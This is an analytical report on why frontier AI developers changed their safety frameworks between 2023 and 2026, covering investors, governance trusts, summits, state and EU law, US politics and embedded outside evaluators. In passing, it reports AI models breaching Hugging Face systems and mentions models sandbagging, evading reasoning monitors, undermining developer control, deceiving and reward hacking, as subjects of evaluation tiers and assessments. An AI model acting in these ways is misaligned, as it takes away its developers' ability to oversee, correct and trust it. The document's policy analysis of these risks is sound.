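Governance can also push a company toward stricter rules. In v3.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the Trust regularly.

Unless the Trust asks for a full outside review, Anthropic has to commission one only for a heavily redacted report on a model past the automated research threshold. The Trust can now ask much earlier than that. Its power to approve reviewers also matters, because a company that chooses its own reviewers may choose lenient ones. Anthropic's rules exclude any organisation with a financial stake in the company, so Amazon and Google couldn't be reviewers.

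The reviewers see nearly everything in the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But a review requested by the Trust can be private, and neither the reviewers nor the Trust can normally block a model.

It isn't clear who proposed v3.2. Anthropic's change log lists the new powers but gives no reason for them. The trustees had some leverage, since they elect most of the board and it has to consult them on changes to the policy. The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, to the board on 14 April, 15 days before v3.2 took effect, according to an Anthropic announcement reproduced in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). He may have supported the change, but two weeks is a short time to propose, draft and approve it.

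The share offering may also have been a reason. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June, 33 days after v3.2 took effect, that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It might have wanted the Trust to have clearer powers before describing it to investors. Competition is a less likely cause, because v3.2 exposes Anthropic to more criticism without making its models easier to sell.

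How much v3.2 matters depends on whether the trustees use it. METR reviewed part of the August Risk Report, but there is no public sign that the Trust requested the review. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October 2026 its four members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may not need to be AI specialists to see that a report needs outside scrutiny, but they must be willing to annoy the company's leaders. Mowshowitz also points out that the co-founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

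### What changes when a company sells shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the company must "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. It refers them to a section on the risks of the company's governance structure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that investors may pay less for shares in such a company. If so, every costly safety commitment could make raising money slightly more expensive for Anthropic.

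Anthropic also warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said that misaligned models inside the company could undermine its research, including its safety research, and that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

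Nolan, comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies, called the risk disclosures in its filing perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz compared the filing with the danger as he sees it, and complained that Anthropic was playing down both that danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic is therefore promising investors progress toward something its own policy treats as dangerous. Max Tegmark made a similar accusation on 18 November, according to Techkoll. That promise gives Anthropic a clear motive to set the research threshold high, but the company had been changing the threshold for months before investors saw the filing, and it had given technical reasons.

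The offering seems to have made Anthropic more open. In its original filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice until afterward that its progress had sped up significantly. A week later, as Zinner found by comparing the versions, it admitted that this had already happened. Anthropic also used an amendment to disclose that it had met the research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. If investors could show that the prospectus had misled them, Anthropic might owe them far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

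None of these disclosures changed the RSP. The only version to take effect after Anthropic submitted its draft was v3.4, 37 days later. In it, Anthropic promised fully unredacted Risk Reports to fewer of its staff. A company preparing to list its shares has a reason to limit who sees sensitive information, because staff might trade on it. Anthropic's stated reason was that some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

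OpenAI's draft filing for a public offering can't yet tell us much about whether investors shape its safety policies. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that the company had submitted the draft confidentially, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it by early December. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the company was preparing for an offering that could value it at around $1 trillion. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that it was also replacing senior executives. Over the same summer, OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach.

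A coming share offering could push a company to weaken its rules or to tighten them. Investors dislike delays, but they would also dislike another breach just before buying shares. The timing of an offering is therefore weak evidence about why a rule changed.

The effect of a rising valuation is also hard to separate from other possible causes of a policy change. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it first promised to pause, and lists its later policy changes alongside the amounts of money involved. Anthropic became far more valuable before it dropped the promise, but over the same period its models became more capable and its rivals stronger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic cited those rivals when explaining its decision.

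### What would settle the question

No public document appears to show an investor, parent company or supplier asking for a particular change to any of these frameworks. Their documented influence is over who sits on the boards, who can review Anthropic's reports and what the company tells investors. The claim that financial backers caused a developer to loosen a safety rule is based on the backers' incentives and the timing of the change.

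Contracts could provide much better evidence. If one of Amazon's payments depended on Anthropic releasing a model by a certain date, Anthropic would face a direct financial penalty for delay. A supplier's right to cut off computing power, or to be consulted on safety rules, would also matter. American companies have to file their most important contracts when they go public, but they can remove some terms, which may be the ones outsiders need.

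Board minutes and drafts would help explain individual revisions. For v2.2, the most useful document would be the request to change the footnote on insiders, including the requester's name. For v3.2, the minutes might show whether the trustees asked for their new powers or the executives offered them. If the directors discussed a rule's effect on the share price before changing it, that would be strong evidence that investors influenced the decision even without asking for anything.

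Testimony is most likely to come from OpenAI, because California is suing the company over its safety practices. Lawyers could ask directors whether Microsoft or prospective investors saw drafts of the framework, and what they said about them. Anthropic's correspondence with the Securities and Exchange Commission may show whether officials asked for the new wording on the research threshold. The regulator normally publishes such correspondence some weeks after it completes its review. Outsiders have no similar way to learn about Alphabet's dealings with DeepMind, where an executive could have settled the matter in a private conversation.

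## Did summits and laws prompt the changes?

Governments can get a company to write or change its safety framework by securing a promise at an international summit or by passing a law. Such promises and laws usually have public dates, so outsiders can more easily check whether they prompted a change than whether an investor's private wishes did.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The United Kingdom hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, in an update written for the summit, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework and listed risks it planned to track, including cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. The first version of the framework came out 53 days after the update and covered the same risks.

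The summit probably affected when OpenAI announced the framework more than whether it wrote one. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks before the summit, and OpenAI explained that it used a different name because models could become much more capable through better algorithms, without a significant increase in scale. OpenAI also planned to use lessons from a joint board with Microsoft that had reviewed GPT-4 before release. A rival's policy and OpenAI's own experience were therefore already influencing it before the summit began.

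The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had a more direct effect. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If safeguards couldn't keep risks below the thresholds, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publicly explain any later change of approach and the reasons for it.

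Publishing a document takes little effort compared with other pledges, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. At Bletchley, for example, four developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to provide access by late April 2024.

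### The rush before Paris

METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and counted twelve by March 2025. Over half of the twelve appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so at least seven companies must have published frameworks within about three months. The Paris summit opened on 10 February, in the middle of that period.

The table combines these counts with the list of companies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An asterisk marks the four companies that signed after Seoul.

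| Companies | Framework | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | May 2024 |
| Magic*, Naver | Yes | Later in 2024 |
| Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia* | Yes | January to March 2025 |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing practices | – |
| Samsung | Only for AI that runs on its devices | – |
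| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI*, Minimax* | None on METR's list | – |

Seven of the nine frameworks that followed Seoul were published in one three-month period. If the nine had been spread evenly over the 19 months to December 2025, we would expect one or two in that time. The seven companies sell different products and release models at different times, so it's hard to think of a cause other than the deadline that would have made them all publish then. They did so even though international summits were turning from safety toward investment and adoption, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

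But some signatories missed the deadline. At the end of May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, thirteen of the original sixteen had no framework. By March 2025, seven of those thirteen had published one, two had produced something narrower, and four had nothing on METR's list. The only penalty for missing the deadline was bad publicity. This may have mattered more to Microsoft or Amazon, which have many government customers, than to a smaller developer.

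All twelve companies that published a framework had also signed the commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did neither. This is weaker evidence of the summit's influence than it appears, because companies chose whether to sign, and those already willing to write a framework had the least reason to refuse. The timing is better evidence, because willingness alone doesn't explain why so many companies published in the same few weeks.

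The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen signatories nine days after the summit opened and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Since only six of the sixteen lacked a full framework, about four companies must have published one that still fell short of the pledge. xAI had published a first version by March, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates xAI's Risk Management Framework to 20 August, six months after the deadline.

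### DeepMind's February 2025 revision

Google DeepMind revised its framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit and in the same week that Meta published its first. DeepMind already had a framework, so the Seoul pledge did not clearly require a new version. DeepMind also launched an experimental Gemini model on 5 February, so either the summit or the launch could explain the timing.

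The content of the revision fits the summit better. DeepMind recommended security levels for protecting model weights, one of the subjects companies were to cover under the Seoul text. DeepMind may still have planned the revision for other reasons and used the summit as a convenient date.

The pledge had less influence on how firm the text was. The Seoul commitments contain no exception like the "may depend on" clause in this version, and DeepMind removed that clause in September 2025, when no summit was near.

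Summits explain little about the later revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI replaced its framework nine weeks after the Paris summit, too late for the change to have been preparation for it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) listed the next summit for 19 and 20 February 2026 in India, and Anthropic released v3.0 of the RSP four days after the scheduled end. But a company revising its policy for a summit would want it ready beforehand, and Anthropic didn't mention the summit in its long explanation of the changes.

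The promise to give reasons for changes also had limited effect. Anthropic and OpenAI published reasons for their main revisions, but Zhu found that readers couldn't fully identify most material changes from companies' public accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control.

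### What the laws require

California gave uneven reporting by companies as one reason for passing a law. According to a finding in the statute, the major developers have made frameworks an "industry best practice", but not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces the finding.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will use if it does. Developers must review the framework at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

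New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish and implement a framework. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains in a comparison with American law. Illinois based its mid-2026 law on the other two.

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then base its decisions to develop and release a model on whether the risks are acceptable.

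None of these rules specifies how well a company's safeguards must work in practice. California relies on developers to design their own, and Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that the state still has to settle, among other questions, how detailed the frameworks should be.

### A law that may have changed a voluntary text

DeepMind's September 2025 revision is the best candidate for a voluntary framework change prompted by law. About ten weeks after the Code came out, the company added a category called "harmful manipulation", the same phrase as in the Code. OpenAI had called its similar category "persuasion". Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, only DeepMind's covered all four of the Code's risks, if we count its misalignment section as loss of control.

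The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several developers had added sections on manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication in 2025, so DeepMind was not alone in addressing these subjects. It is also uncertain whether the Code influenced DeepMind or the reverse. Developers commented on several drafts of the Code, so DeepMind's staff could have read the phrase in a draft or supported its inclusion. Still, law explains the choice of these risks better than new evidence does, given that OpenAI had recently removed persuasion from its framework.

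Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents instead of making similar additions to their voluntary policies. This suggests that the Code alone was not enough to change such policies.

### Two documents in place of one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major developer to publish such a framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The document covers weapons, sabotage by AI, loss of control and cyber offence. Cyber offence isn't among the main threats in the current RSP.

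Anthropic said that the RSP would remain its voluntary statement of best practice and might differ from what regulators require. Keeping the two separate can reduce a company's legal risk. Anthropic's three-day delay in testing was at worst embarrassing under a voluntary policy, but it could have broken the law if the deadline had been in a legal framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore put only what the company is sure it can do in the legal document, and keep more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy.

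The separation isn't complete, because California's ban on misleading statements might also apply to a false claim in a voluntary policy.

OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Its Preparedness Framework was already public and may have met the law's requirements in the meantime. The two documents overlap, but their differences closely match what the laws require.

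| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | All four of the EU Code's risks, with self-improvement under loss of control |
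| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once every 12 months |
| Explaining changes | By OpenAI's own procedure | Log and justification within 30 days of a material update |

OpenAI almost certainly wrote this document in response to law. It took the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from California's statute, and its description of the cyber tiers repeats the Code's phrase "risk estimates and other suitable metrics". OpenAI's legal department also oversees updates to the document and decides which ones are necessary.

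### Practice or paperwork?

The laws may be making companies manage risks they would otherwise neglect. Companies may instead be using the law's terms to describe what they already did, while staying free to loosen the policies that matter.

OpenAI's biological thresholds support the second reading. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, and the top cyber tier does the same. OpenAI also added a Tier 1, although it had dropped its own lower levels a year earlier. When OpenAI announced the document, it said the document "applies relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

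Manipulation is a more revealing case because OpenAI had stopped tracking it. OpenAI now covers it again, but calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It took a similar position when it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. As far as the document shows, the law led OpenAI to address manipulation again but not to resume testing for it. The published text is only a summary for EU purposes, so the full version may contain more.

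OpenAI's treatment of loss of control is better evidence that law can add something. The Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for a model's ability to escape oversight and leaves sandbagging, for instance, on the research list. In the new document, a model reaches Tier 2 if it matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says these tiers may change substantially, but it must now decide which tier a model is in and justify accepting the risk. It also promises to decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. These duties create work for staff, though outsiders can't yet see whether it has changed a release.

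Anthropic's experience shows how little the laws restrict voluntary policies. In December 2025 the company wrote that SB 53 would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. It rewrote the RSP 67 days later and dropped its promise to pause. The change was public, but SB 53 did not apply to it because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

The evidence does not show that the laws caused the loosening. OpenAI weakened several commitments in April 2025, before California or New York had passed their laws, and companies could always change their voluntary policies. A separate legal document may make companies more comfortable changing those policies, since they can point to the duties that remain. But Anthropic complained that governments had done too little, which suggests it was not using regulation as an excuse.

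The laws may also have influenced v3.0 less directly. Anthropic said that the non-binding public goals in its Roadmap were partly drawn from the transparency approach it had been promoting for legislation. It had endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it (Anthropic, 2025). The company seems to have shaped the debate about the law and then applied the same approach to itself.

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach also came before any law required them. SB 53 didn't cover the incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the bill the governor had vetoed. On 21 August 2026, three days after announcing that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models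 still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI had once opposed the law. The company had already started the kind of monitoring it wanted the law to require, so a stronger law would have burdened its rivals more than OpenAI.

The evidence so far suggests that the laws mainly changed paperwork at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had detailed policies before anyone required them. The laws probably matter more for developers that had few written policies, because they now have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

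The Code may soon require a more substantial change at OpenAI. In September 2026 the company designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and Critical has the same definition as Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the May document. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. To comply, OpenAI would have to define a level of hacking ability beyond Astra's, which the Preparedness Framework has never done.

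OpenAI also has to complete its first yearly assessment under SB 53 by about 1 January 2027. It has not set a date for the new Preparedness Framework. If both appear around the same time and both include a new cyber tier, law would be a likely reason for the timing and the tier.

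## Did the 2025 political turn toward competitiveness weaken company policies?

Companies also respond to the laws they expect, and in January 2025 the United States government gave them reason to expect fewer. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

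The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. According to a briefing by the law firm Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the government would concentrate on deregulation, permits, procurement and export controls to secure American dominance in AI.

The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In 2026 the White House proposed a federal law to override them, but it had not passed by July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). California, New York and Illinois enacted their own laws, so companies could expect regulation to continue, though with less of it from the federal government.

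### How politics can reach a private policy

A change of government can alter what a company gains by keeping a strict safety rule, even though a president can't repeal the company's framework. Companies sometimes adopt rules partly to make a law less likely. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year, and the company thinks that dropping it would add 30 percentage points to the chance of a law costing $40 million a year. The expected cost of dropping the safeguard is then $12 million a year, so the company keeps it. If dropping it would add only 10 points under a new government, the expected cost falls to $4 million and the company saves money by dropping the safeguard. Since no official asked for the change, outsiders would find no record of a request to explain it.

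Breaking a safety promise can also do less harm to a company's reputation when the government is telling everyone to move faster. A government is also a large customer, and it can refuse to buy from a company whose rules restrict what it wants to do. It can also punish a company for keeping those rules, and other companies may loosen theirs to avoid the same treatment.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

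Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, fifteen days after Trump took office.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that supports national security, among other goals. This resembles the administration's language, but a company that wanted defence contracts might have said the same under any president.

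Google's rivals started working with the military under Biden. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates the company's support for American forces to June 2024. Google was therefore following its competitors as much as the new government. The two influences can't be separated by date, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, on the day of Trump's inauguration. Vance's speech can't have caused Google's change, because it came a week later.

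Google DeepMind's safety framework is a better comparison, since the company published the second version on the same day Google dropped the pledge. Most of the changes were additions, which Google would have had little reason to make if it had simply wanted to please a government that disliked talk of safety. Unlike the framework, the pledge ruled out business with a large customer. This suggests that government contracts mattered more than the general political mood.

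### Safety frameworks during the turn

The evidence is mixed on whether the turn weakened safety frameworks generally. If it had, several companies should have loosened their frameworks after January 2025 but not before. Seven companies published their first frameworks between January and March 2025, as the US government was losing interest in AI safety. Anthropic had already loosened some of its rules in October 2024, before the election. DeepMind added manipulation to the risks its framework covers two months after the Action Plan.

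OpenAI's April 2025 revision is the best evidence of political influence. OpenAI loosened several commitments in it, 12 weeks after the inauguration. The company also removed persuasion from the risks it tracked, which hints at a political motive because persuasion was the risk most likely to antagonize the new administration. The administration regarded much work on misinformation as censorship, and in its Action Plan it called for removing references to misinformation from the government's own guidance on AI risk.

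But OpenAI kept its limits on using its tools for political campaigning, which a company trying to avoid that fight might also have dropped. Anthropic had already declined to track persuasion while Biden was in office. Politics may have made the removal easier, but OpenAI didn't cite it, and its stated reasons would have applied under either president.

In February 2026, Anthropic mentioned the political climate when it dropped its promise to pause, but it was refusing a government demand that same week.

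### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion.

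Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even where outdated laws still allowed it. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, because he thought current models were too unreliable, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for defence. Anthropic could therefore later drop its limit on weapons, but not the one on surveillance, without changing its principles.

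According to Amodei, the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to force Anthropic to remove the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He said the last two threats contradicted each other, because the department would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

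The government carried out most of its threats. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology (quoted in Reason, *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of making a "disastrous mistake" that put American lives at risk. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI at about the same time. The Pentagon had other suppliers, which made its threat to drop Anthropic more credible.

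The contract at stake was worth $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning that much in little more than a day, so it could afford to lose the contract alone. The label was more dangerous because Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in military contracts, but it also argued in court that partners were reconsidering their deals, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026).

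The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March. Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and retired military leaders had supported Anthropic's case, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 28 August the California court found the Pentagon's designation to be "unlawful retaliation".

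Four weeks later, in a separate case under a different law, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, allowing it to keep Claude out of its systems. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

This dispute is strong evidence that a company's policies can come under direct political pressure, and that the company can resist it. Keeping both limits did Anthropic real harm, although it probably helped the company with staff and customers who shared its concerns. The dispute is weaker evidence about safety frameworks, because the limits were in Anthropic's contracts, not its RSP, and the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude in particular ways, not less testing for dangerous capabilities. Hegseth met Amodei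 on the day v3.0 of the RSP took effect, but v3.0 was a complete rewrite that the company must have finished before then.

The dispute may have had more influence on other developers. A company that saw Anthropic lose government business and spend months in court might decide not to write a similar limit. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because no document would change.

### The White House accord

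By September 2026, the White House was asking AI companies for more safety work. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

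Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
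- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They left open the possibility of turning the measures into law, but the accord itself creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignores it faces no penalty, and two of the accord's layers depend on people the company employs.

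Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. For OpenAI, the outside auditor was the most significant part, because the company had dropped its own promise of outside audits 17 months earlier.

The accord was a smaller political reversal than it might appear. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House had recently agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The administration still wanted to win the race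 and preferred to leave safety to the companies, but it now wanted them to show they were managing it.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The clearest changes after the accord concerned outside evaluation, but the companies had promised them earlier.

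| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Amodei calls for mandatory testing by outside experts |
| July | OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to permanent outside evaluators, and Altman promises the same |
| 22 September | OpenAI publishes its priorities and principles for outside assessors |
| 29 September | The six companies sign the White House accord |
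| 15 October | Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun work with employee-like access |
| 16 November | OpenAI names its first four embedded assessors |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June proposal for a law that would give an agency the power to block dangerous models, much as American aviation officials can ground unsafe aircraft. In September he stopped waiting for such a law, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave two reasons for urgency: models were increasingly able to build their successors, and the industry had suffered a string of safety incidents, including some at Anthropic.

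Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that having evaluators with "employee-like access" was a great idea and that "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

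Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the September commitment and the accord. Besides METR, the company named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, but Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information and used it heavily on METR's November assessment. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material.

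OpenAI's programme is narrower. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
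| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said that this was not what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Access to staff matters because employees can point out questions the assessors have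 failed to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The programme is still an improvement on what came before. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's sample contracts required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing. In the new pilot, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can say so.

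### Politics or incidents?

OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside evaluation during the 2025 turn toward competitiveness and strengthened it when the White House began asking for safety measures. A political explanation would predict both changes, but the incidents of summer 2026, which came between them, better explain the strengthening.

OpenAI restricted its own research in July and announced the rewrite of its framework in August, before the White House had asked for anything like the accord. Both companies promised embedded evaluators 17 days before the signing. They may have known that an accord was coming, but the reasons Amodei gave were about the models. According to Basu, Altman also said on the day of the signing that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing, which the accord did not require, until it could "make confident safety decisions".

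The incidents probably prompted the accord too. Its clause about models that hack into systems in unintended ways closely matches what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer. If the incidents caused both the accord and the companies' changes, the two would have happened close together even if the accord had no effect on the companies.

The accord may have influenced what OpenAI delivered, possibly for the worse. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its assessors as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord requires an independent evaluator but not employee-like access, so OpenAI could meet the White House's standard while falling short of its own. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

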